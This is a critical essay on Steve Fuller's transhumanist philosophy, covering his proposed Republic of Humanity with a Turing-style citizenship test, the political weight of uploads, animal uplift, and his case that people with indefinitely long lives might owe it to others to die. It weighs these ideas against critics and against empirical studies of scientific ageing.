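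Fuller sees transgender recognition as an earlier case of the same kind. He says a society that lets people change its basic categories gives them access to more things, but nobody yet knows how it would hold together. He thinks transhumanists should be leading that discussion. In his 2022 essay *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?*, he discusses the word "cishumanity", modelled on "cisgender", for the view that being human means being born *Homo sapiens*. In a later chapter, he describes the approach of Sorgner, his series editor, as "cishuman" because Sorgner quickly dismisses the idea of flourishing in digital form.

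The book reprints the Transhumanist Bill of Rights as an appendix. Zoltan Istvan, founder of the Transhumanist Party and its 2016 candidate for US president, took the document to the Capitol in December 2015. Its third article proclaims morphological freedom. Other articles would entitle humans, cyborgs and "sentient artificial intelligences" to an indefinite lifespan, class involuntary ageing as a disease, and stop religious or cultural views from holding up research on longer life. The fourth article calls for "every reasonable precaution" against existential risk, which fits oddly with Fuller's proactionary position.

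Fuller doubts that liberalism leads to morphological freedom as smoothly as the interview suggests. In the 2016 article he argues that John Locke's liberalism assumed a rough natural equality. On this view, people have different strengths and weaknesses but in a similar mix, so they need each other about equally and have reason to make a social contract. People who can add to their capacities at will may stop needing others. In *Transhumanism and the future of capitalism* (2017), Fuller concludes that this could amplify the inequalities capitalism already produces.

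Locke's position is stronger than that. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he does argue from people's shared species and faculties. But he also says that people can differ in virtue and merit and still be equal in the sense he means, which is that nobody is naturally subject to another person's will. On that view, a much cleverer person gains no right to rule. The idea that people are equal because none is strong enough to be safe from the rest is closer to Thomas Hobbes's view.

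Fuller's point about responsibility is better. Locke held people responsible for their own past actions, whereas earlier courts might treat a noble and a serf differently for the same murder. Transhumanists say a lot about extending memory and lifespan, but much less about what makes the enhanced person the same as the earlier one. Fuller thinks their outlook suits a welfare state, which pools risks across a population. For example, Istvan's proposal for a universal basic income would let people try out a new form and abandon it if it went badly, much as bankruptcy law lets owners abandon a failed business. Pooling risks could pay for the failures, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether to convict someone for what a previous self had done.

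### What a human adds

Kurzweil's plan left open why anyone would keep biological humans. Fuller says in the interview that policymakers already face a version of this question, because automation now threatens jobs in medicine and law as well as manual work. In *Doing Justice To Machines In An "Organicist" World* (2015) he also points out that human abilities look more impressive than they are when compared with those of machines, because roads, buildings and consumer goods are designed around human beings.

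His fullest answer is in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Humanity on a Budget, or the Value-Added of Being 'Human'*, an essay close in theme to a section of the book. He sees two ways humans might still add value. They could be the originals that no copy can replace, in which case the law would settle who did something first, as it does with patents. Or they could be fugitives, always moving on to something machines can't yet do. Either way, he says, the idea that being human is valuable in itself is "long gone".

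Both answers value people by their output. A newborn baby has originated nothing, and neither a newborn nor someone with advanced dementia can outperform a machine at anything. The fugitive's position also gets worse as machines improve, because fewer people will be able to stay ahead of them. Fuller may be right about what employers will pay for, but that is a separate question from whose life matters.

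Biological people do have the advantage of needing little energy, since a brain uses about 20 watts. In the 2016 article, Fuller says that a million computers, each simulating one person, would need far more resources than a million living people. But human brains have a lot in common, so one computer might simulate many of them. He imagines a thousand simulated people using about as many resources as one living person. They would in effect share a body, and might pick up one another's memories until they merged into a hive mind. Needing little energy doesn't protect people's jobs, though, because a machine can do a lawyer's work without simulating a lawyer's brain.

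Fuller also wants humanity to use less of nature. In the interview he supports ecomodernism, a high-tech environmentalism that he discusses in the book's first chapter. On this view, humans show how exceptional they are by doing more with less, giving up fossil fuels and no longer living "on the back of dead animals". Some rich countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew, but the world's use of raw materials has roughly tripled since 1970. Fuller's other plans would add to the demand. He admits in the 2016 article that a society of uploads, cyborgs and enhanced animals would take questions about energy "to a whole new level".

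### The Republic of Humanity

Fuller told the FUTURES Podcast that the main political challenge for transhumanism is to find a common standard by which such different beings could recognise one another as equals. He defines a republic as a society of equals who have typically earned citizenship by reaching some standard. His Republic of Humanity would be open to candidates with any kind of body. He set it out at length in *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity*, a 2015 article whose section headings closely resemble several in the book's second chapter.

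Fuller criticises the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights for giving rights to every member of *Homo sapiens* simply for belonging to the species. He objects that this makes human status hereditary, when it used to be something people achieved. He adds that for most of recorded history, most members of the species did not count as fully human. In his republic, every candidate would have to "earn the status of 'human'" by meeting criteria set by the existing members.

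Fuller calls the entry exam Turing Test 2.0. In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge questions a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Fuller likes that the judge ignores what the respondent is made of, and he wants privacy laws that would give examiners a candidate's track record but hide its material origin. Without such laws, he fears, examiners would treat every resemblance to themselves as a trick, like Narcissus in Ovid's poem, who was frightened off when the nymph Echo repeated his own words to him.

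Promising animals and machines that fell short of the standard would get help through gene therapy, prosthetics or training. Fuller calls research to this end "uplift", a word he takes from the science fiction writer David Brin. He regards compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination as uplift that states have so far offered only to humans. In *Human Being=Homo Sapiens* (2014) he suggests that newcomers could enter in stages, the way countries join the European Union.

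An uploaded person ought to pass easily, because the test makes no distinction between carbon and silicon. Fuller has met a very early candidate, BINA48, a talking robot head modelled on Rothblatt's wife, and found it "insightful albeit rambling". It is harder to decide how much political weight uploads should have. In the 2016 article he borrows a rule from the British pop charts, which counted 100 streams of a song as one download. By analogy, 100 people running on computers would together count as much as one living person. On his own illustrative figures, a thousand uploads would use as much energy as one living person and have ten times the political weight. An upload that could copy itself could also gain extra votes. The ratio would therefore matter a great deal, but it is arbitrary. The chart compilers changed theirs to 150 in January 2017, a month after Fuller's article came out.

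On Fuller's view, an ape would need uplift, or enhancement to human-like abilities, before it could apply to count as human. He prefers uplift to the sanctuaries that animal rights activists want, which he compares to apartheid. He also complains that the activists claim rights for animals without any matching duties. A New York appeals court reasoned similarly in 2014, when it refused to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person because chimpanzees can't bear legal responsibilities. Babies can't either, but the court replied that human beings collectively can. This reply relies on species membership, which Fuller wants to abolish as a criterion.

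The ape can't agree to the procedure beforehand. George Dvorsky, a transhumanist who supports uplift, thinks that an enhanced animal would remember its old life and see that the new one was better. This is adaptive preference formation again, since the procedure would also have shaped the animal's judgement of it. Fuller concedes that the animal might have to give something up, and that Dvorsky's position is close to "the classic defence of imperialism". A friend and colleague of his goes further in Adam Writes Everything's *How Far Could Animal Rights Go Anyway?* (2016), calling uplift a "cross-species imperialism" in which humans decide that becoming more like them is an improvement. Fuller answers that sanctuaries also limit animals, by treating what they are used to as all they could ever want. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the ape would want to be a citizen.

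The republic looks worst in the case of the third applicant, an unenhanced human who fails the test. If belonging to the species is not enough, this person is not a citizen. Fuller would offer what he calls Welfare State 2.0, which recognises an obligation to everyone "capable of being rendered 'human'", but he doesn't say what happens to people who are not capable. In the 2022 essay he stresses that the new test is meant to select beings for inclusion, whereas Turing's was meant to pick out the computer, but any test that some people fail also excludes people.

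Fuller himself describes an easy repair, the Catholic philosopher Daryl Wennemann's view that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is sufficient but not necessary for being a person. Every human would then count as a person from birth, while apes and machines could still earn that status. Fuller would dislike the privilege this gives to birth, and it is arguably unfair to make apes pass a test that babies do not have to take. Still, unequal entry requirements seem much better than expelling people who already belong.

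### Who sets the test

Fuller leaves the decision about who counts as human to existing members, who must live with the consequences. He admitted in *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (2014), an exchange with Lauren Griffith, that no current measure captures the full range of human intelligence. He also argues in the 2015 article that cognitive tests historically opened up politics, because people no longer needed to be wealthy to take part. That is true of some places, but in the American South officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Those officials could choose the questions and mark the answers as they pleased. Fuller notes in the same article that older republics of equals worked like "gated communities".

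If the republic's first enhanced citizens set a standard for citizenship that suits them, the next generation of unenhanced people may fail it. Citizens would still be equal to one another, but the republic could have fewer and fewer unenhanced people in it.

Frodeman makes a similar objection in Issues in Science and Technology. He complains that Fuller says nothing about what enhancement would cost, whether only the rich would get it, or how politics could keep augmented people from dominating the "normals". The book's section heading "A peaceful but costly transhuman future?" doesn't refute him. Its subtitle is about the added value of being human, and in the Lifeboat Foundation essay on that subject, "cost" means what people have to put up with to be human, not the price of a treatment.

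When asked in the interview for the most dire ethical dilemma facing transhumanism, Fuller put inequality first and said that without the right politics the world would become "very radically divided and divisive". He relies on a welfare state to prevent this. But in the 2016 article he blames the fiscal troubles of existing welfare states on people who live longer without paying correspondingly more tax, and life extension would presumably add to those troubles. A welfare state also works by lifting people at the bottom, so it would not stop people far above the standard from ruling everyone else. Frodeman is therefore right about domination, even if he is unfair about Fuller's concern for inequality.

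Leaving enhancement to individual choice would not solve this. Thomas (2024) points out in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that emphasizing choice lets transhumanists hold individuals responsible for the consequences of accepting or refusing enhancement.

### Zombies

Fuller had already written about people who turn down enhancement in *We May Look Crazy to Them* (2015), an essay for the IEET. It describes people who expect to live no more than 100 years, think this is desirable, and assume that big changes do more harm than good. If they are wrong, Fuller writes, they are the living dead, and transhumanists have three options: kill them, avoid them or bring them fully to life. He says killing them "has always proved such an attractive option" because zombies use up resources. He expects most readers to prefer the third option, and ends by asking how to persuade people that a longer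 life would be more than a longer "zombiehood".

Rick Searle, a writer affiliated with the same institute, called the comparison "obscene" in the comments below the essay. He wrote that people who choose to die would simply be what we now call human beings, and that the rhetoric reminded him of racist talk about savages and of anti-Semitic propaganda. David Roden, a philosopher writing as turingcop in *Politics as Zombie Warfare*, argued that the essay betrays humanism. Humanists, he argued, are committed to giving reasons and to changing their minds when someone else has better ones, but nobody expects to learn anything from a zombie. Even the third option breaks this commitment, because it treats opponents as people to be cured. Roden adds that accepting a shorter life can be rational, for example if someone wants to settle in space.

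Fuller replied that he was being ironic, and that he meant to show transhumanists what their praise of indefinite life implies about everyone else, which they fail to notice. This is believable, because the unflattering conclusion does follow from premises that some transhumanists hold. But he weakened this defence in the same discussion by saying he agreed with Stalin that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. He added that violence for progress, though always regrettable, may be necessary if those responsible compensate for the damage. Readers could hardly be expected to tell which of his remarks were ironic. Searle's next essay, on his blog Utopia or Dystopia, was *Stalinism as Transhumanism*.

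The zombie image returns in the book's conclusion, but reviewers disagree about who the zombies are. According to Hewitt, Fuller's conclusion says that the rest of society sees transhumanists as zombies. But Lynch quotes a line from the conclusion (p. 198) that repeats the essay's wording and makes ordinary people the zombies. Lynch's direct quotation is better evidence than Hewitt's paraphrase. Hewitt may have combined the two halves of the essay's title, in which transhumanists look crazy and everyone else looks like a zombie. When the interviewer raised the conclusion's theme of transhumanism's bad public image, Fuller didn't mention zombies and blamed the "narcissism" of some transhumanists.

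## The case for death in a world of very long lives

In his zombie essay, Fuller mocks people who believe a limited life is desirable, but his third chapter, "Death as a transhumanist lifestyle choice", gives several reasons to agree with them. Most transhumanists want to abolish death. Fuller wants people to be able to live indefinitely, but he thinks those who can may owe it to others to die.

He calls the study of this problem necronomics, an economics of death that covers both the costs of a death and the value it can have. The word appears in the title of his 2013 essay "Making Death Worth Its Cost: Prolegomena to any Future Necronomics", published in a volume of the *Death and Anti-Death* series, and the chapter's third section has the same title. Frodeman explains in *Issues in Science and Technology* that once technology makes death a choice, dying becomes an economic decision, and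 people weigh how their death could affirm their life.

Fuller also proposes a positive necropolitics in this chapter. The political theorist Achille Mbembe made the word "necropolitics" widely known in a 2003 essay about the power to decide who may live and who must die, and Fuller wants a more hopeful version. He and Emilie Whitaker reject the ideas that death is the negation of life and that its terms are "non-negotiable" in *Beyond the Negativity of Death*, their call for papers for a special issue of the journal Social Sciences with a 2015 deadline. They suggest treating death as a spur to productivity, a sacrifice for a group, or something that improves a reputation. Lynch rejects most of the book but finds this part useful as an answer to Zoltan Istvan's "neurotic, fear-based" attitude to death.

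### From limited time to a duty to make room

In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Fuller starts from the old philosophical idea that life has meaning because people know it will end. They can't do everything they want to, so they have to choose how to spend their time and energy, and these choices give their lives meaning. He thinks transhumanists have only banal things to say about the meaning of an endless life, such as that people could go on holiday forever.

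This supports having some limit, but it doesn't establish how long a life should be. Someone with 800 years would still have to choose, and some choices are final however long a person lives, since nobody can raise the same child twice. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearable because people would run out of things they wanted to do. Fuller, by contrast, would object to a life of endless consumption even if the person enjoyed every minute.

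Fuller next argues that other people may experience the meaning of a life more than the person who lives it. This is plausible, and good teachers are an example. But he also says that people who die young sometimes leave a more profound legacy than those who "hang around past their sell-by date", and suggests that there may be an optimal time to leave. This argument is much weaker, because people remember the few who did something remarkable before an early death and forget the rest. Nobody knows what any of them would have done later, and some people do important work late in life, as Immanuel Kant did when he published the *Critique of Pure Reason* at 57.

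Fuller then argues that new generations can see the world in radically new ways because they arrive without the "baggage of history". He thinks that what makes humans exceptional belongs to the species, not to each individual. People who could live indefinitely would still have obligations to humanity, and one may be to make room for newcomers. The book seems to contain a similar idea, since Lynch cites pages 149 and 171–72 for Fuller's complaint about people who won't repay their debt to society by contributing to a collective future.

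If a population stays the same size, longer lives mean fewer births and a smaller share of young people. Suppose the number of births is the same every year and everyone dies at 80. People under 25 then make up 25/80 of the population, or about 31%. If everyone dies at 800 instead, they make up 25/800, or about 3%. In a world of eight billion people, births would fall from 100 million a year to 10 million.

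When a listener accused Fuller of worrying too much about overpopulation, he largely agreed that the number of people was not the main issue. He worries more about a sustainable population in which the same people live forever.

### Whether new ideas need new people

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Studies give little support to the idea that older scientists refuse to accept major new theories, but there is better evidence that eminent scientists discourage others from entering their fields.

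David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in 1978 by comparing scientists' ages with their written opinions on evolution in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution at the end of the decade were about ten years older on average than those who had accepted it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Hektoen International, which puts the number of scientists at 78, slightly overstates the result by reporting that age had no influence. It also mentions a study of geologists in which the older ones accepted plate tectonics sooner.

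In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) asked what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. An algorithm grouped papers on similar subjects into 3,076 small fields around the dead scientists' work. The researchers compared these with 31,142 fields around eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on criteria including the scientist's age and the citations to their work.

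After a star died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase was larger for influential work, with non-collaborators publishing about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1%. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep them out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive.

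The study is good evidence that a star's departure can open a field to newcomers. But the newcomers came from other fields and were not necessarily young, so the study doesn't show that new ideas need a new generation. A star's retirement might have had the same effect. The study also covers ordinary biomedical research, whereas Fuller cares most about people who overturn a way of seeing the world.

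Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to do so, which is a reason to keep some older scientists around.

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. Younger scientists produced more "disruptive" papers, which later researchers cite without also citing the older work behind them. Older scientists were better at combining existing ideas in new ways. With each year of a scientist's career, the average age of the work they cited rose by about a month. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, adds that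 the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before that scientist's first publication.

The same study attributes part of the ageing of American science to the end of mandatory retirement for professors in 1994. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes both this conclusion and the measure of disruption. American scientists were already citing older work before 1994, and France, Germany and Switzerland, which still have mandatory retirement for professors, don't produce more disruptive science than the United States.

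All this evidence comes from people with ordinary lifespans. Today's older scientists have ageing brains and administrative duties as well as long memories, and life extension might prevent the brain ageing. Lynch also suggests that longer lives have already helped to prolong youth by giving people more time for schooling before they have to work. Someone who lives to 800 might spend a century as a student. Fuller's argument requires long memory to be a problem by itself, which these studies can't establish.

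### Whether a useful death could be a duty

Even if newcomers bring better ideas, nobody has a duty to die for them. A healthy person's organs could save several lives, but hardly anyone thinks that person has a duty to give them all up, even if doing so would be admirable. Society can't demand a gift, so it matters that Hewitt describes Fuller's proposal as lifting the taboo on suicide "as a gift to the remaining population", whereas Lynch writes of a debt.

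Fuller is cautious about this in the interview. He says that death should "at least" be voluntary, and that there "may" be a moral responsibility to leave at some point. He rightly defends people who would turn down an endless life against transhumanists who call them crazy. But he also says that not everyone "will be allowed to live forever". Someone would have to decide who was allowed, and this is the power Mbembe's essay was about.

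A duty to make room would fall hardest on the old and the ill. The old might be perfectly healthy in Fuller's imagined future, but treatments would probably reach some people late and fail for others. Those who needed the most care would be the easiest to accuse of taking up space. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1997 that people can have a duty to die when their survival would heavily burden their families, and he accepted that the duty grows stronger with age. If people had a duty to make room, a sick person who wanted to live would have to justify staying alive and might agree to die out of guilt, which would hardly be a voluntary choice.

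Fuller also recalls a classical view that suicide was justified once someone had done everything they thought they could. People can be badly wrong about this, especially when they are ill or in despair. If, as Fuller says, people can completely change how they see the world, nobody could be sure that they had nothing left to do. His argument about making room concerns people who could otherwise live for centuries, so it gives nobody a reason to die today.

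Less drastic rules could achieve much of what Fuller wants. Universities could limit how long anyone runs a laboratory, and funders could reserve money for newcomers. But these rules would not create more newcomers. If the population can't grow, each birth requires someone else to die, and Fuller would have to show that people who don't yet exist have a stronger claim to live than people who are already alive. That is very hard to believe when the living want to stay alive.

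### Starting again, leaving Earth and living on as data

Fuller does offer alternatives to dying. The title of the chapter's fourth section refers to a "case for periodic rejuvenation", and the call for papers to "a re-booting of life". Repairing the body, as de Grey proposes, would not be enough, because Fuller's complaint is about people who remember too much. To solve that problem, rejuvenation would presumably have to make them forget a great deal. They might then see the world afresh, but they would lose their memories of the people and projects that made them want to go on living. If they forgot nearly everything, it is not clear that they would have survived.

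Another option is to send the very old to settle other planets, which Fuller calls "a great use for Methuselah". This would let the population grow. In the invented example, keeping 31% of people under 25 while everyone lived to 800 would require growth of about 1.5% a year. The population would then double every 46 years, a rate no planet could support for long. Lynch points out that existing probes would need about 80,000 years to reach the nearest star, and that even a crew on Mars would have to survive there for 500 days before the planets lined up for the trip home. Fuller complains in the interview that transhumanists would rather talk about going to other planets than work out how to live properly on this one.

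People could also leave something of themselves behind. Many already store their photographs, messages and recordings on social media. After they die, software can use this material to produce new text, audio or video in their style, and to hold conversations with their relatives. Fuller calls this the digital afterlife, and one of his doctoral students, Debra Bassett, has written about the industry that sells it. Unlike mind uploading, it needs only data about the person and doesn't try to preserve their consciousness, so the dead person experiences nothing. Fuller expects this difference to become harder to explain as the imitations improve.

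The difference will still matter to anyone who wants to survive. Lynch compares a digital copy of a mind to a cloned mammoth, which would be nearly an identical twin of the original animal rather than a continuation of its life. He also asks who would supply the energy and do the repairs, since digital recordings tend not to last as long as people.

The digital afterlife is more reasonable as a legacy. Lynch compares the carefully scripted social media legacy discussed in the book (pp. 19–20 and 140–42) with that of the Roman philosopher Seneca, who told his friends he was leaving them the image of his life. But Seneca was dying on Nero's orders, which makes him a poor model for a free choice. A digital legacy could also defeat Fuller's purpose. If outsiders avoid a field while its leading figure is alive, they may also avoid one where a convincing imitation of that figure is still answering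 critics.

### Mass extinction as creative destruction

The chapter's last section, "Death as a virtue of living systems: From mass extinctions to creative destruction", extends the argument from individuals to whole systems. "Creative destruction" is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and firms drive out old ones under capitalism. Hewitt reports that Fuller draws on Schumpeter and Marx as well as Darwin. The mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago gave mammals room to spread, much as a bankrupt firm leaves customers and workers for its rivals.

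When a firm fails, though, its workers can find other jobs, whereas the members of an extinct species are dead. Other species may benefit, as mammals did from the dinosaurs' extinction, but often only after millions of years. If humans died out, nobody would be left to benefit from the new ideas that Fuller values, unless enhanced successors had already taken over. The argument also relies on nature as a model, even though Fuller says elsewhere that humans are special because they break out of nature's cycle of birth and death.

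Fuller wants humanity to come out of its disasters more ambitious, and he does not welcome catastrophe for its own sake. In the interview he criticises the philosopher Nick Land, whose "Dark Enlightenment" he calls a nihilistic "evil twin" of transhumanism. In Fuller's account, Land expects accelerating technology to wreck the planet and wants this to happen, because the survivors would learn humility and live as one species among others. The two men's aims differ, but people who died in the disaster would lose just as much either way.

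### Frodeman's argument from mortality

Frodeman claims that transhumanism's success would end humanity. He bases this on the idea, taken from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), that giving and receiving care makes people human. He argues that immortals would look after themselves, so caring for them would make no sense. Solidarity and political action also depend on a shared sense of vulnerability. People who could not be harmed would have no reason to support one another through dangerous times.

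The argument works best against complete invulnerability, which medicine could not provide. People who never aged would still have accidents. If one in a thousand of them died each year, they would live about a thousand years on average, and all of them would eventually die. They could also be injured, lonely or heartbroken. A child's mortality is not the only reason parents comfort the child when it cries. Frodeman extends his warning to doubling the human lifespan, but people already live about twice as long on average as they did two centuries ago, and they still care for one another.

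He is more persuasive about relations between generations. He writes that elders who enjoyed perpetual youth and "refused to exit the stage" would disrupt the rhythms of life. Fuller agrees, telling the FUTURES Podcast that people may have a responsibility "to get off the stage at some point". Frodeman complains that the book doesn't explain what would happen if people stayed in their jobs into their second century. This is unfair, because the book has a whole section on generational change, although Fuller's remedies are sketchy.

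Frodeman wants to slow technology down and respect "the natural arc of life", which would keep the present limit on lifespan for everyone. Fuller wants to remove the limit and then persuade some people to die anyway. His plan gives individuals more freedom, but old people would have to justify staying alive, which they don't have to do now.
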